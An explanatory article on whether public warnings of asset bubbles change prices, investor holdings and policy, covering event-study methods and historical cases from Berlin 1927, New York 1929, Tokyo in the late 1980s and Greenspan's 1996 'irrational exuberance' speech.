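# Do Expert Warnings of Asset Bubbles Change What Investors and Policymakers Do?

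## What counts as a warning and how its effect can be measured

An asset bubble is a period in which the price of an investment, such as shares or houses, stays well above its value, largely because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. When the price collapses, banks that own the asset or have lent to its buyers lose money and cut back their lending, which leaves even people who never bought the asset short of credit. For about a century, economists and central bankers have publicly warned that fast-rising prices were too high. Central bankers did so in Berlin in 1927 and in Tokyo in the late 1980s, and officials and academics have done so over AI shares in 2025 and 2026.

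When a central bank raises interest rates to cool the stock market, it also makes borrowing more expensive for firms and home buyers who have nothing to do with it. A public warning is appealing because, if it works, it avoids this side effect.

The best-known verdict is that official warnings do not halt a mania, a bout of frenzied buying. It comes from *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), Charles Kindleberger's history of financial crises, later revised by Robert Aliber. Kindleberger and Aliber write that the evidence suggests this, or at least that "many crises followed warnings that were intended to head them off". Their examples include the banker Paul Warburg, who spoke out in February 1929, and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US central bank, who spoke of irrational exuberance in December 1996. *The Boy Who Cried Bubble* (Asako and Ueda, 2014) adds the Bank of Japan's warnings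 in the 1980s. Prices kept rising after all of these warnings.

The verdict combines a strong causal claim, that warnings cannot halt manias, with a much weaker one, that crises followed warnings. The second claim describes only the order of events, and it would be just as true if the speakers had simply predicted the crises correctly.

A longer list of failed warnings would not settle the matter either. Kindleberger covers only crises that were major in size and effect, and leaves out those that proved manageable. If a central banker had warned early in a boom, lenders had pulled back and prices had levelled off, no crisis would have followed and the book would have left the episode out. Testing whether warnings work requires a record of all warnings, including those that no major crisis followed, and an estimate of what prices would have done without them.

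### Bubble, fundamental value and warning

Kindleberger defined a bubble as a price rise that continues over an extended period and then implodes. A later edition of his *Manias, Panics and Crashes* puts the length of the rise at fifteen to forty months. This definition suits historians, but nobody can apply it until the crash has happened. If a warning caused the price to fall gradually instead, the boom would not count as a bubble.

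Economic theorists usually compare the price with the asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given the income its owner can expect from it. In *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, that value is the sum of all future payments, with later payments counting for less because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. For a share that will pay dividends d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on in the coming years, with an interest rate r:

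fundamental value = d₁/(1+r) + d₂/(1+r)² + d₃/(1+r)³ + …

Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, adds that owners pay more than this because they believe they can resell at an even higher price. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) collects statements that "most economists" prefer one particular definition and contrasts them with the wide variety of definitions in use.

Nobody can observe the formula's inputs. Valuing a house this way means forecasting the rent on its site in 20, 50 and 100 years. Small disagreements about growth lead to large differences in value. A share that will pay a $4 dividend next year, with its payments discounted at 7 percent a year, is worth $100 if the dividend grows by 3 percent a year forever and $133 if it grows by 4 percent. An expert who expects 3 percent growth will call a price of $130 a bubble, and a buyer who expects 4 percent will think it fair. Both have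 done the arithmetic correctly, and the expert's warning gives the buyer no reason to change the forecast unless it comes with evidence about growth.

A warning is a public statement by an expert or official that an asset is overpriced or that its price may fall sharply. A rise in interest rates does not count because it is an action, though a warning may accompany it. Warnings can concern value or risk, and the evidence for the two can differ. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) found 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry more than doubled within two years and also beat the market by over 100 percentage points. On average, returns afterwards were no worse than the market's. But the chance of a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40 percent within two years, was 53 percent after a run-up of that size and only 20 percent after one half as large. These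 figures support warnings of a heightened danger of a crash, but not warnings of poor returns based on the price rise alone.

A warning is a false alarm if the predicted fall does not happen within the period the warning covers. Many warnings have no stated period, so they can never count as false alarms and give investors little help in deciding when to sell.

### Prices, holdings and policy

Kindleberger and Aliber's verdict is about prices. A warning may also change what investors believe and hold, and it may lead a government or central bank to act. One of these effects can occur without the others.

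If a warning persuades cautious investors to sell to more confident ones, the price may hardly move, even though the losses from a later crash will fall on different people. An investor may also accept the warning but keep the shares in the hope of selling before others do, which economists call riding a bubble. A survey would detect that investor's change of belief, but prices and trading records would not.

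Policymakers respond to warnings more slowly than investors do. A warning about house prices might lead a regulator, a year or two later, to cap the size of mortgages relative to income. The cap might then limit the damage from a fall in prices that the warning did not prevent. Researchers can look for effects on policy in minutes, votes and rules, which sometimes cite the warning directly. It is hard to show that the regulator would not have acted anyway, since the regulator usually had the same figures that alarmed the expert.

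### Three ways a warning could work

Investors may respond to a statement because it contains news about value. This is called the information channel. Suppose a central bank examines the books of the country's lenders and reports that a third of new mortgages have gone to people who already own several flats. Investors who had thought the demand for housing came from families now lower their estimate of what housing is worth.

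Through the signalling channel, a warning changes what investors expect the speaker to do next. For example, if a central bank governor says share prices are too high, investors may expect an interest rate rise soon and sell because borrowing will cost more, even if they think the governor is wrong about value.

Under the coordination channel, a warning gives investors a common moment or belief on which to act together. For example, a hundred fund managers might all privately think a share is overpriced but keep holding it because the others are still buying. They learn nothing new about the company from a prominent warning, but each now knows that the others have heard it too and may decide it is time to sell.

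Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2011), in *Central bank communication on financial stability*, take the ideas of signalling and coordination from research on governments' interventions in currency markets. They treat the quality of the central bank's analysis as part of the coordination channel. Treating information as a separate channel is useful because the channels differ in who can use them. A professor with new data can inform investors as well as a governor can, but cannot raise interest rates. Repetition also affects the channels differently. A second warning with the same facts adds no information, and a signal should lose its force if no action ever follows, but a repeated warning could still bring more investors to the same belief.

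### The event study

Researchers mostly use event studies to find out whether a warning moved prices. An event study compares returns after an event with the returns a statistical model predicts would have occurred without it. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard account of the method.

The researcher first defines the event and the event window, the days over which to look for an effect. MacKinlay's example uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies and a window running from 20 trading days before each announcement to 20 after it. Starting the window before the event captures the effect of any news that leaked early.

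Next comes a model of normal returns. The simplest assumes that a share earns its usual average return every day. The more common market model ties the share's return to that of the whole market:

normal return = α + β × market return

The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier stretch of data, 250 trading days in MacKinlay's example, so that the event cannot distort them. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, and its average over many events shows whether events of that kind tend to move prices.

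Suppose a central bank warns about the shares of its country's banks, which have in the past moved 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in world markets (α is zero). World markets rise 0.5 percent on the day of the warning, so the model predicts that bank shares will rise 0.6 percent. They fall 0.9 percent instead, an abnormal return of minus 1.5 percentage points. If the abnormal return the next day is plus 0.4 points, the two-day cumulative abnormal return is minus 1.1 points, and part of the effect has already reversed.

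Researchers can measure the effect of an earnings announcement by comparing the company's shares with the market, but a warning about a whole stock market needs a different benchmark. Born and colleagues compare each country's financial shares with a world index. They also allow for the country's recent price trend, its recent volatility and how far its index is from its long-run average, and they estimate the model only from days with no central bank statement within 60 business days on either side. The method assumes that one country's central bank statements do not move the world index. That assumption is safe for Norway but doubtful for the United States. A U.S. warning may pull down the world index too, in which case the method would understate the effect.

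MacKinlay justifies short event windows on the ground that rational markets reflect an event in prices at once, but anyone who warns of a bubble is claiming that prices in this market do not reflect value. If investors take months to act on a warning, a two-day window will miss their response. A longer window could capture it, but Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, find serious limitations in studies that follow prices for a year or more, though they judge short-window methods quite reliable. Since Kindleberger's manias last fifteen months or longer, testing whether a warning halts one requires the long windows for which the method is weakest.

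### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Experts choose when to warn, and they have little reason to call shares overpriced until prices have risen a long way. Prices often keep rising after that. Of the 40 run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues studied, 21 ended in a crash. Even in those, prices rose another 30 percent on average and peaked about six months after the run-up first met the researchers' criteria. A forecaster who had warned of a crash on that date in each case would have been right all 21 times, but would typically have looked wrong for about half a year.

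The bias can also run the other way. Born and colleagues studied speeches and interviews in which central bank governors discussed financial stability, a wider category than bubble warnings. Financial shares fell by an average of 3.7 percent in the 60 business days before such a statement, compared with a rise of 3.1 percent before ordinary days. Governors often speak when markets are already in trouble, so the speech may not be the cause of a further fall afterwards. This bias affects central banks' regular financial stability reports less, because they come out on dates set in advance.

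A warning may come on the same day as employment figures and a large company's results, and researchers cannot separate their effects using daily prices. Averaging over many warnings helps if the other news is as often good as bad, but it helps less when the warnings are close together in time. If five officials give warnings in the same anxious month, those warnings are closer to one event than five. Kothari and Warner show that treating such events as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

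People also remember warnings selectively. LSE's *Q and A with Robert McCauley on Manias, Panics and Crashes* (2023) lists Kazuo Ueda, on Japan in the late 1980s, and Robert Shiller, on the late 1990s and mid-2000s, among the economists who successfully identified bubbles. People who called a bubble that never burst seldom make such lists. If someone had warned about all 40 of the run-ups above and no investor had listened, a historian of crashes would find 21 warnings, all correct and all ignored. The historian would miss the other 19, which concerned industries whose prices rose on average by a further 46 percent over the next two years.

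Finally, a price that keeps rising might have risen more without the warning. If an index gains 10 percent in the six months after a speech but would otherwise have gained 16 percent, the speech had a sizeable effect, even though the rising index makes it look as if everyone ignored the speaker.

### How many episodes it takes

Even a good model of normal returns leaves ordinary market noise unexplained. A share index might have daily changes with a standard deviation of 1 percent, meaning that about two days in three fall within 1 percentage point of the average. If daily changes are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation over a window grows with the square root of its length. Over 60 trading days, about three months, it is 1 percent × √60, or about 7.7 percent.

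Suppose that a warning lowers prices by 3 percent over those 60 days. That would be a large effect for a speech, worth $3 billion on a market of $100 billion. But it could not be detected in a single episode, because even with no warning the index would fall short of its expected path by 3 percent or more about one time in three.

Averaging over several episodes reduces the noise. With n independent episodes, the standard error of the average, which measures how far chance is likely to throw it off, is 7.7 percent divided by √n. Researchers usually want an effect of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. For a 3 percent effect, that takes about 27 episodes (3 = 2 × 7.7/√n). Even then, a study would reach that threshold only half the time, because its estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true 3 percent. Reaching it four times in five would take a little over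 50 episodes.

The length of the window makes a great difference. The table repeats the calculation for the same 3 percent effect.

| Window in trading days | Standard deviation of the price change | Episodes for the effect to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 3 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 9 |
| 60 | 7.7% | 27 |
| 250 (about a year) | 15.8% | 112 |

One episode may be enough to measure a warning's effect if investors react within a day, but there have been too few episodes to measure a reaction that takes months. Greenwood and colleagues count only three episodes since 1925 in which the US stock market as a whole returned more than 100 percent in two years. Their 40 industry run-ups overlap, and four of them belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s. Volatility also tends to rise in booms that end in a crash, and if it is 2 percent a day, the 60-day calculation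 gives 107 as the number of episodes needed.

Comparing a country's share prices with a world index reduces the number of episodes needed. If the index accounts for half of the variance in those prices, 14 episodes will do in place of 27. Born and colleagues pool more than 1,000 statements from 37 central banks, though many of these fall in the same crisis years, and most are much milder than a declaration that shares are in a bubble. Experimenters can avoid the shortage of episodes by deciding at random who reads a warning, which also removes the problem of timing. These experiments mainly measure beliefs and individual choices, since nobody can assign a warning at random to half of one stock market.

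## Central bank warnings in Berlin 1927, New York 1929 and Tokyo 1986–1990

Three central banks backed their warnings with very different degrees of force. In 1927 the German central bank threatened to cut off credit to banks that lent too much to share buyers. The US Federal Reserve criticized such lending in February 1929 but did not change its interest rate until August. The Bank of Japan expressed concern about rising prices in 1986 while it was still cutting its interest rate.

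### Berlin, 1927

Berlin share prices rose 164 percent after adjusting for inflation between December 1925 and April 1927, according to Voth's *With a Bang, not a Whimper* (2003). Germany was recovering from the hyperinflation that had ended in late 1923, and foreign money was flowing in. Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, feared that this money might leave as suddenly as it had come. He also complained that speculators spent their gains on foreign cars and other imported luxuries. And he wanted to reduce the reparations Germany owed after the First World War, which was harder to argue for while a booming stock market made the country look rich.

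Schacht also thought shares were too expensive. On 7 March 1927 he told the cabinet that in 1913 shares had paid dividends worth 3.97 percent of their price, only about half a point less than bonds had paid. Shares now yielded 3.44 percent and bonds 7.12 percent. He reasoned that investors would accept so much less income from shares only if they hoped to sell them for more.

Schacht put pressure on the banks instead of raising interest rates, the usual remedy, because Germany had fixed its currency to gold and a higher rate would have drawn in still more short-term foreign money. The banks held little cash and relied on borrowing from the Reichsbank, and he threatened to reduce or stop this lending to any bank that did not cut its loans to share buyers. On 12 May the Berlin banks jointly announced large cuts to these loans. Share prices fell by an average of 11 percent the next day, which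 became known as Black Friday.

By the evening of 13 May, one widely used index stood 22 percent below its level of 3 May. Together with that day's fall, this implies that prices had already lost about 12 percent before 13 May, so an event study that began on that date would miss about half the fall. Economists had also been arguing publicly that week, in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, about whether the stock market really took money away from industry. In November the index was still down by a quarter, and it did not regain its old level until after the Great Depression.

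Voth attributes the fall mainly to what economists now call the signalling channel. Loans to the stock market in April 1927 came to only 7 percent of the value of all shares, compared with 25 percent in 1910, so a cut in those loans should not have caused a crash by itself. But investors concluded that the Reichsbank would not tolerate further price rises. Anyone who believed that could expect a return only from dividends, which were low.

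Gissler (2015), in *A margin call gone wrong*, gives the loans a larger role. Some banks had to cut their lending much more than others, and German companies had close ties to particular banks. Gissler compared companies by bank and found that shares linked to the affected banks fell by over 12 percent in four weeks while their volatility doubled. Fear of the Reichsbank alone should have hit all shares about equally. However, this comparison would not show a fall common to all shares, which Voth's explanation covers. Both effects were probably at work.

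It is unlikely that investors sold because they had learned something about what shares were worth. Schacht had given his comparison of yields to the cabinet, and he publicly called the market a bubble in a speech after the crash.

#### Was there a bubble?

Voth argues that Schacht misread his own figures. Dividend yields are low when buyers pay too much, but also when dividends are temporarily depressed. German share prices were about half their 1913 level, and dividends had fallen by 72 percent.

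If dividends grow at a constant rate g, the formula for fundamental value simplifies to

price = d(1 + g)/(i − g)

where d is the latest dividend and i is the yearly return investors require. Writing y for the dividend yield, d divided by the price, and solving for g gives the growth that buyers must be expecting:

g = (i − y)/(1 + y)

The dividend yield averaged 3.8 percent between December 1925 and April 1927. An investor who wanted a return of 8 percent a year after inflation therefore needed dividends to grow by about 4 percent a year (0.042/1.038). They had grown at about that rate between 1870 and 1913. From April 1927 to December 1930 they grew by 6.3 percent a year.

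Nobody in 1927 could know the last of these figures, and dividends collapsed in 1931 and 1932. Voth treats the collapse as a result of the Depression that investors could not have foreseen. A critic could answer that a fair price in 1927 should have allowed for some risk of a slump. There were also signs of worry at the time, as firms that traded shares for later delivery had to put down 15 percent as security in 1927, up from 5 percent in 1925.

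Statistical tests are less helpful here, because the steepest part of the boom lasted only 16 months. Without a bubble, share prices and dividends should move together in the long run. Voth found that they did over the later 1920s, but that the link disappeared in those 16 months unless the test also included interest rates. The comparison with other countries is more persuasive. In five countries that had just ended very high inflation, share prices rose by an average of 6.6 percent a month over the following year. German share prices rose by 4.0 percent a month, even when measured from the starting date that gives the highest figure.

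#### The cost

German companies relied heavily on selling new shares. In 1926 new issues were worth a third of the country's net investment, and after May 1927 they dropped sharply. To estimate the damage, Voth assumed that share prices would have risen 2 percent a year from April 1927 without the intervention. By the end of 1928 they would have been 16.6 percent higher than they actually were. Based on the past relationship between share prices and investment, investment could have been 7 to 15 percent higher.

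Voth acknowledges that this figure is rough, because the relationship might have changed under a different policy. In the same calculations, interest rates explain about twice as much of the movement in investment as share prices do. Historians also disagree about the effect of the crash. Voth cites Gerd Hardach, who thought it was severe, and Albrecht Ritschl, who thought it was slight. Voth claims only that Germany's downturn would not have come so early, not that the country would have escaped the Depression.

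Schacht did not curb short-term borrowing from abroad either. It rose from 300 million marks in the first quarter of 1927 to 1.1 billion in the second. On 10 June the Reichsbank raised its interest rate after all.

### New York, 1929

The Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy before it issued its warnings. According to Cogley (1999), in *Monetary Policy and the Great Crash of 1929*, it raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, from 3.5 to 5 percent between January and July 1928. It also sold more than three-quarters of its government bonds, which took cash out of the banking system. Share prices still rose 39 percent that year.

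This was partly because banks were not the only lenders. Companies with spare cash lent it to stockbrokers, who lent it on to their customers. These loans "for account of others" grew from $1.63 billion at the end of 1927 to $3.36 billion at the end of 1928, according to figures reproduced by the economist Irving Fisher in *The Stock Market Crash—and After* (1930). *The Work of the Stock Exchange* describes how high interest rates only attracted more money from such lenders. The Federal Reserve had no power over them because they did not borrow from it.

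By early 1929, Federal Reserve officials disagreed about what to do next. George Harrison, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to raise the discount rate again. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington preferred what it called direct action, as Richardson, Komai and colleagues explain in *Stock Market Crash of 1929*. The Board asked the regional reserve banks to refuse credit to banks that lent to speculators, and it turned down several of New York's requests for a higher rate.

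#### The Board's statement

On 6 February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board publicly complained that speculative loans were absorbing too much of the country's credit and had raised the cost of business loans by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. It added that banks had no reasonable claim to borrow from the Federal Reserve to finance speculation. The Board repeated the text in a letter to the Senate later that month (Federal Reserve Board, 1929).

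The Board also said it did not want to be "an arbiter of security speculation or values". Its statement was hardly a warning in the sense used here, because the Board took no view on whether shares were overpriced or likely to fall. The statement also contained no threat like Schacht's. The Board said it would not interfere with a bank's lending as long as the bank did not use Federal Reserve money for it. A memorandum written to the Board after the statement shows that its powers to stop banks from using Federal Reserve money this way were still being worked out.

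Investors reacted nevertheless. On Friday 15 February the interest rate on call money, which brokers borrow and must repay on demand, jumped from 6.5 to 10 percent, and shares fell sharply that day and the next. TIME's *Federal Reserve v. Speculation* attributed this to several small causes combined: a council of bankers had endorsed the warning, the reserve banks were selling securities, and commercial banks had called in about $60 million of loans. But the discount rate had not changed. The following Monday call money eased to 7 percent and share prices rallied.

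Meanwhile, officials were signalling that little more would happen. TIME reported that an unnamed "high official" thought the Board had gone as far as it would go, and there were hints that this was Andrew Mellon, the Treasury secretary. The Evening Post (1929) of 9 February suggested that such remarks were meant to keep prices from falling too fast. It also mentioned an alleged leak of the Board's statement, which some speculators had used, and a rise in British interest rates at about the same time. Either could have moved prices that week, so the statement's effect is hard to isolate even in the first days after it.

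The Senate responded faster than the Board. On 11 February it asked the Board to suggest laws against harmful speculation. The Board replied that it expected banks to cooperate and would consider legislation if they did not. Congress did not give the Board power over loans for buying shares until 1934, five years after the crash.

#### Warburg and National City Bank

The banker Paul Warburg gave his warning in March 1929. According to *Times Recalls Mr. Warburg's Warning*, a JTA report on his death, he told Americans that they were rushing towards catastrophe. Asako and Ueda place the warning in February and mistakenly call him the chairman of the Federal Reserve at the time. Warburg had been the Board's vice governor, but only from August 1914 to August 1918, according to the introduction to *Statements and Speeches of Paul M. Warburg*. The Federal Reserve Board's bulletin for April 1929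 lists Mellon as chairman and Roy Young as governor. The error turns a private banker's opinion into an official warning that investors ignored. Warburg could not raise interest rates, and investors had no reason to read his words as a sign that anyone would.

Later in March, fear of tighter credit led to a wave of selling in which more than eight million shares changed hands. Charles Mitchell, president of National City Bank and a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded by offering $25 million in call loans. He said his bank had "an obligation which is paramount to any Federal Reserve warning". Senator Carter Glass, who had helped write the Federal Reserve Act, attacked him for the offer, but the bank made the loans and the selling stopped. Anyone who had sold in February for fear of the Board could now see that a large bank could openly defy it.

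National City's own economists were less confident. On 18 April the bank published a circular, which Fisher quotes, explaining that credit growing faster than business leads to excessive speculation and "an eventual crash".

Share prices went on rising after the warnings of early 1929, and Asako and Ueda conclude from this that Warburg's had no effect. But dividends rose faster than prices. By Cogley's figures, the ratio of share prices to yearly dividends reached 30.5 in January 1929 and then drifted down until July, during the months in which the Board and Warburg gave their warnings. Cogley attributes the fall to the interest rate rises of 1928. The warnings may have helped, but one market over six months is too little evidence to separate the two effects.

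#### The August rate rise

Share prices rose sharply again in July, and in August the Board let New York raise its discount rate to 6 percent. The Dow Jones index of leading industrial shares fell about 4 percent the day after the announcement, but it recovered within weeks and closed at 381.17 on 3 September, a level it did not pass until 1954. The increase, which the Board had put off for half a year, did not stop the rise at once either, though shares peaked less than a month later.

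#### Babson and Fisher

On 5 September 1929 Roger Babson, a well-known business forecaster, told his annual conference that "sooner or later a crash is coming". He expected the Dow to fall 60 to 80 points. The index fell about 3 percent that day, a drop that became known as the Babson break.

Babson held no official position, had no new information and named no date. By his own account, he had said the same thing at the two previous conferences. Fisher notes that the Dow stood at 194 when Babson spoke in 1927. An investor who sold then would have missed a near doubling of prices over the next two years. Even at the bottom of the 1929 crash, on 13 November, the index was at 199. It fell well below 194 only later, on its way to a low of 41 in 1932.

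Fisher, then one of the most widely quoted economists in the country, replied the same day that there might be "a recession of stock prices" but that he did not expect a serious crash. In mid-October he said prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau. The panic began about a week later, and by mid-November the Dow had lost almost half its value. Babson was right that prices would fall, but the index fell by more than twice as many points as he had predicted.

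Babson's speech would ordinarily have made little impression, Fisher later wrote, but the collapse of the Hatry business in London forced British investors to sell their American shares, and Britain's finance minister, Philip Snowden, then blamed an American "orgy of speculation" for high interest rates in London. Together these events drew attention to how much investors had borrowed. The speech could then have worked through the coordination channel, since people who were already nervous had heard the same thing at the same time. It is unclear from that month's reports whether it did. In the week of 23 to 30 October, lenders outside the banking system withdrew $1.38 billion in loans to brokers. Total loans to brokers fell by only $1.10 billion, so banks must have replaced part of the money.

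#### What the warnings were right about

Economists still disagree about whether shares were overpriced in 1929, although the crash seems to vindicate Babson and Warburg. McGrattan and Prescott estimated the value of American companies from their productive capital and tax rates, and concluded that shares were undervalued even at the peak. By their estimate, Fisher was right that shares were not overpriced, but he failed to foresee the fall in prices.

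Cogley makes a different argument. After the crash the price-dividend ratio was roughly what it had been in early 1928, when the Federal Reserve began to raise rates. If the crash brought prices down to fair value, they must have been fair when the tightening began. If they were too high in early 1928, they were still too high even amid the pessimism of November 1929. Prices may have become excessive between those dates, but in that case the Federal Reserve began its campaign against a bubble before there was one.

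### Tokyo, 1986–1990

The Bank of Japan is the clearest example of a central bank whose actions contradicted its words. The best-known account is *The Asset Price Bubble and Monetary Policy* (2001), by Okina, Shirakawa and Shiratsuka, three economists connected with the Bank. It states, in a passage that Asako and Ueda quote, that the Bank "had already voiced concern" in the summer of 1986 about fast growth in the money supply and in asset prices. Yasushi Mieno, then deputy governor, compared the situation to dry wood, which can easily catch fire.

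The Bank was then halving its discount rate, from 5 percent in January 1986 to 2.5 percent in February 1987, according to Mises Wiki's *Japanese asset price bubble*. The yen had risen steeply, and the cuts were meant to help struggling exporters. The final cut came more than half a year after the Bank had voiced its concern, and the rate stayed at 2.5 percent until May 1989. The warning would have misled an investor who took it as a sign of what the Bank would do next.

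Mieno's image of dry wood may also have drawn attention to the wrong danger. Asako and Ueda read it as a warning about inflation, but consumer price inflation stayed very low. *Policy Responses Asset Price Bubbles Japan The US* (2023) quotes the economist Michael Mussa, who called Japan the "poster child" for central banks paying attention to asset prices, because consumer prices hardly moved while share prices, land prices and credit soared. Anyone who judged the warning by consumer prices would have concluded that the danger was smaller than Mieno suggested.

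Okina and his colleagues concede that the Bank "could not succeed in persuading the public". As Bank employees, they had an interest in showing that it saw the danger early, but they also admit this failure. Their explanation of the boom, in which "intensified bullish expectations" are central, is consistent with it. Shiratsuka's *The asset price bubble in Japan in the 1980s* likewise describes a euphoria about the country's economic future that lasted several years. People who believed that Japan would grow much faster from then on could accept all of the Bank's figures on money and credit and still think that land and shares were worth the price.

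At the end of 1989 the Nikkei index of Japanese shares stood at 38,916, about three times its level in the autumn of 1985. The Bank of Japan had begun raising its discount rate in May 1989, taking it from 2.5 to 4.25 percent before the index peaked, and raised it to 6 percent in 1990. That spring the Ministry of Finance also told banks not to let their property loans grow faster than their total lending. *Explaining Asset Bubbles in Japan*, by Ito and Iwaisako, identifies a sharp increase in such lending as the start of the boom. By October 1990 the Nikkei had dropped to nearly half its peak, and land prices later began a decline that lasted for years.

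Yutaka Yamaguchi, a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, said in a speech published by the Kansas City Fed (1999) that he and his colleagues were still haunted by the question of whether earlier action would have helped. Posen (2003), in *It Takes More Than a Bubble to Become Japan*, thinks the Bank should have raised rates sooner for ordinary economic reasons, but that this might not have stopped the rise in asset prices. He also blames Japan's long stagnation mainly on other problems in its economy rather than on the fall in asset prices.

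### Did action matter more than words?

The price movements in the three cases seem to depend on how strongly the central bank backed its warnings, but the timing of interest rate rises undermines that explanation. Prices fell at once in Berlin, where the central bank backed its warning with a threat. They wavered in New York, where it made no threat, and kept climbing in Tokyo, where its policy contradicted its warnings.

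| City | Main official warning | Policy at that moment | First tightening to peak in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | None in public; the banks announced loan cuts on 12 May 1927 | Threat to cut off central bank credit | Prices fell within days |
| New York | Board's statement of 6 February 1929 | Discount rate at 5% after the rises of 1928, with no further rise until August | About 20 months |
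| Tokyo | Bank of Japan's concern in summer 1986 | Discount rate on its way down to 2.5% | About 7 months |

The Federal Reserve raised its rate by 1.5 percentage points in 1928, and the Bank of Japan raised its by 1.75 points between May and December 1989. Shares kept rising in both periods despite the increases. Most people who bought shares on credit in 1928 expected to make far more than an extra 1.5 percent a year, so the higher cost of borrowing gave them little reason to stop.

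Schacht's threat applied to the stock-market loans themselves, and the lenders depended on the Reichsbank. The Federal Reserve had no such power over American companies that lent their spare cash, and even banks could lend freely if they used their own money. This may be the most important difference between Berlin and New York. If so, the Board could not have matched Schacht's success just by being firmer, because that would have pushed more of the lending to companies it did not control.

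Who gave the warning also mattered. Investors in Berlin heard one message, from the man who controlled the banks' credit. In New York, the Federal Reserve Board, the regional reserve bank, the Treasury secretary and the head of the largest bank opposing the Board all gave different messages within two months. The Bank of Japan did not fully control its policy in the 1980s, and a ministry had to impose the limits on property lending.

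The three cases differ in too many ways to tell how much of the contrast came from the policy behind the warnings. The best evidence comes from New York, where the Board's statement stayed the same from week to week, but shares fell when call money became expensive and rallied when it eased without a rise in the discount rate. This suggests that investors cared more about what would follow the statement than about its argument. Experimenters can test this properly by raising the interest rate in one laboratory market but not in an otherwise identical one.

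Babson had no power over policy, but his speech still lowered the Dow by about 3 percent in a day, not much less than the 4 percent fall after the rate rise a month earlier. Neither fall ended the boom immediately, and one-day falls of 3 or 4 percent were not rare in that year's volatile market.

Of these interventions, Schacht's moved prices most, but it hurt companies that needed to sell shares to build factories. Voth concludes that measures aimed only at speculators are no safer for the wider economy than a general rise in interest rates. The evidence that shares were overpriced is also weakest for Berlin, so Schacht's threat was forceful but based on a mistaken valuation.

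## Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" remark and the technology stock boom, 1996–2000

Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, or Fed, from 1987 to 2006. In a speech on 5 December 1996 he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. Share prices fell around the world within hours and recovered within weeks, and US shares then doubled before peaking in March 2000. The Fed releases transcripts of its meetings after five years, so readers can compare what Greenspan told the public with what he told his colleagues.

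### The briefing of 3 December 1996

Two days before the speech, the Fed's governors met privately with nine outside experts. John Campbell of Harvard and Robert Shiller of Yale told them that shares were very expensive by historical standards. *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (Campbell and Shiller, 2001), an updated version of their argument, uses the dividend yield, which had averaged 4.65 percent since 1872. A yield far below the average can return to it only if dividends grow unusually fast or prices do badly.

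Campbell and Shiller checked whether changes in dividends or in share prices had brought the dividend yield back to its average in the past. The starting yield explained only a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in dividend growth before the yield next crossed its average, but 63 percent of the variation in share price changes. Nearly all the adjustment had come through prices, so a very low yield suggested that prices would fall.

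The argument was much less useful for deciding when to sell. The yield had taken from one to twenty years to cross its average again, and it explained less than 1 percent of the variation in prices over a single year. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Shiller told the governors that shares would be a poor investment over the next ten years if history was a reliable guide. That forecast was wrong, as the Standard and Poor's 500 index of large US companies (S&P 500) rose from 744 on the day of Greenspan's speech to about 1,415 ten years later, a gain of roughly 50 percent after inflation, before counting dividends.

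The briefing probably had little to do with Greenspan's decision to speak out. Other guests disagreed with Campbell and Shiller, and Greenspan had already told colleagues in September that the stock market had a bubble problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Irrational exuberance*, reports that Greenspan had used a similar phrase in 1959, when, as a 33-year-old adviser, he told Fortune that he was worried about "over-exuberance". However, an article in CFO suggests that the briefing made a deep impression on him, and Shiller's wife joked in a Christmas letter, quoted by Investment Executive, that her husband feared he had caused a worldwide slide in shares.

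A newswire falsely reported that Greenspan's comments at the meeting had led David Shulman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers to advise clients to cut their shareholdings from 50 to 45 percent of their portfolios. Murray and Hiday (1996), in *Market Experts Talk, Fed Chairman Greenspan Listens*, reported Shulman's correction that he had written the advice a week earlier and that Greenspan had said very little at the meeting.

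### The speech and the first day

Greenspan's (1996) speech, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, was mostly about the history and independence of the Fed. He said that low inflation makes the future less uncertain and so justifies higher share prices. He then asked, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", which might lead to long declines like Japan's. He also asked how the Fed should take that into account when setting interest rates. Part of his answer was that central bankers need not worry about a bubble if its collapse does not harm the wider economy, and he said the crash of 1987 had done little harm.

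Greenspan's audience and the press took his question as a warning, though he had not said that shares were overpriced. According to R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*, he later wrote that he had been "choosing my words very carefully".

Tokyo's market was already open when Greenspan spoke. According to Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* (2005), Japan's main index fell 3.2 percent, Hong Kong's 2.9 percent and Germany's 4 percent, and London's was down 4 percent at one point. In New York, the Dow fell 144 points, or 2.2 percent, at the open but recovered most of the loss by the close, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Irrational Exuberance 20 Years On*. Elfenbein (2014) reports in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* that the S&P 500 ended the day down 0.64 percent.

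An event study that used only US closing prices would find almost no evidence that the speech moved the market. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1 percent, the index falls by at least 0.64 percent on about one day in four. The government also published its monthly employment figures that morning, which makes the US reaction harder to interpret. The overnight falls abroad are better evidence, since several markets are unlikely to have dropped 3 or 4 percent together by chance.

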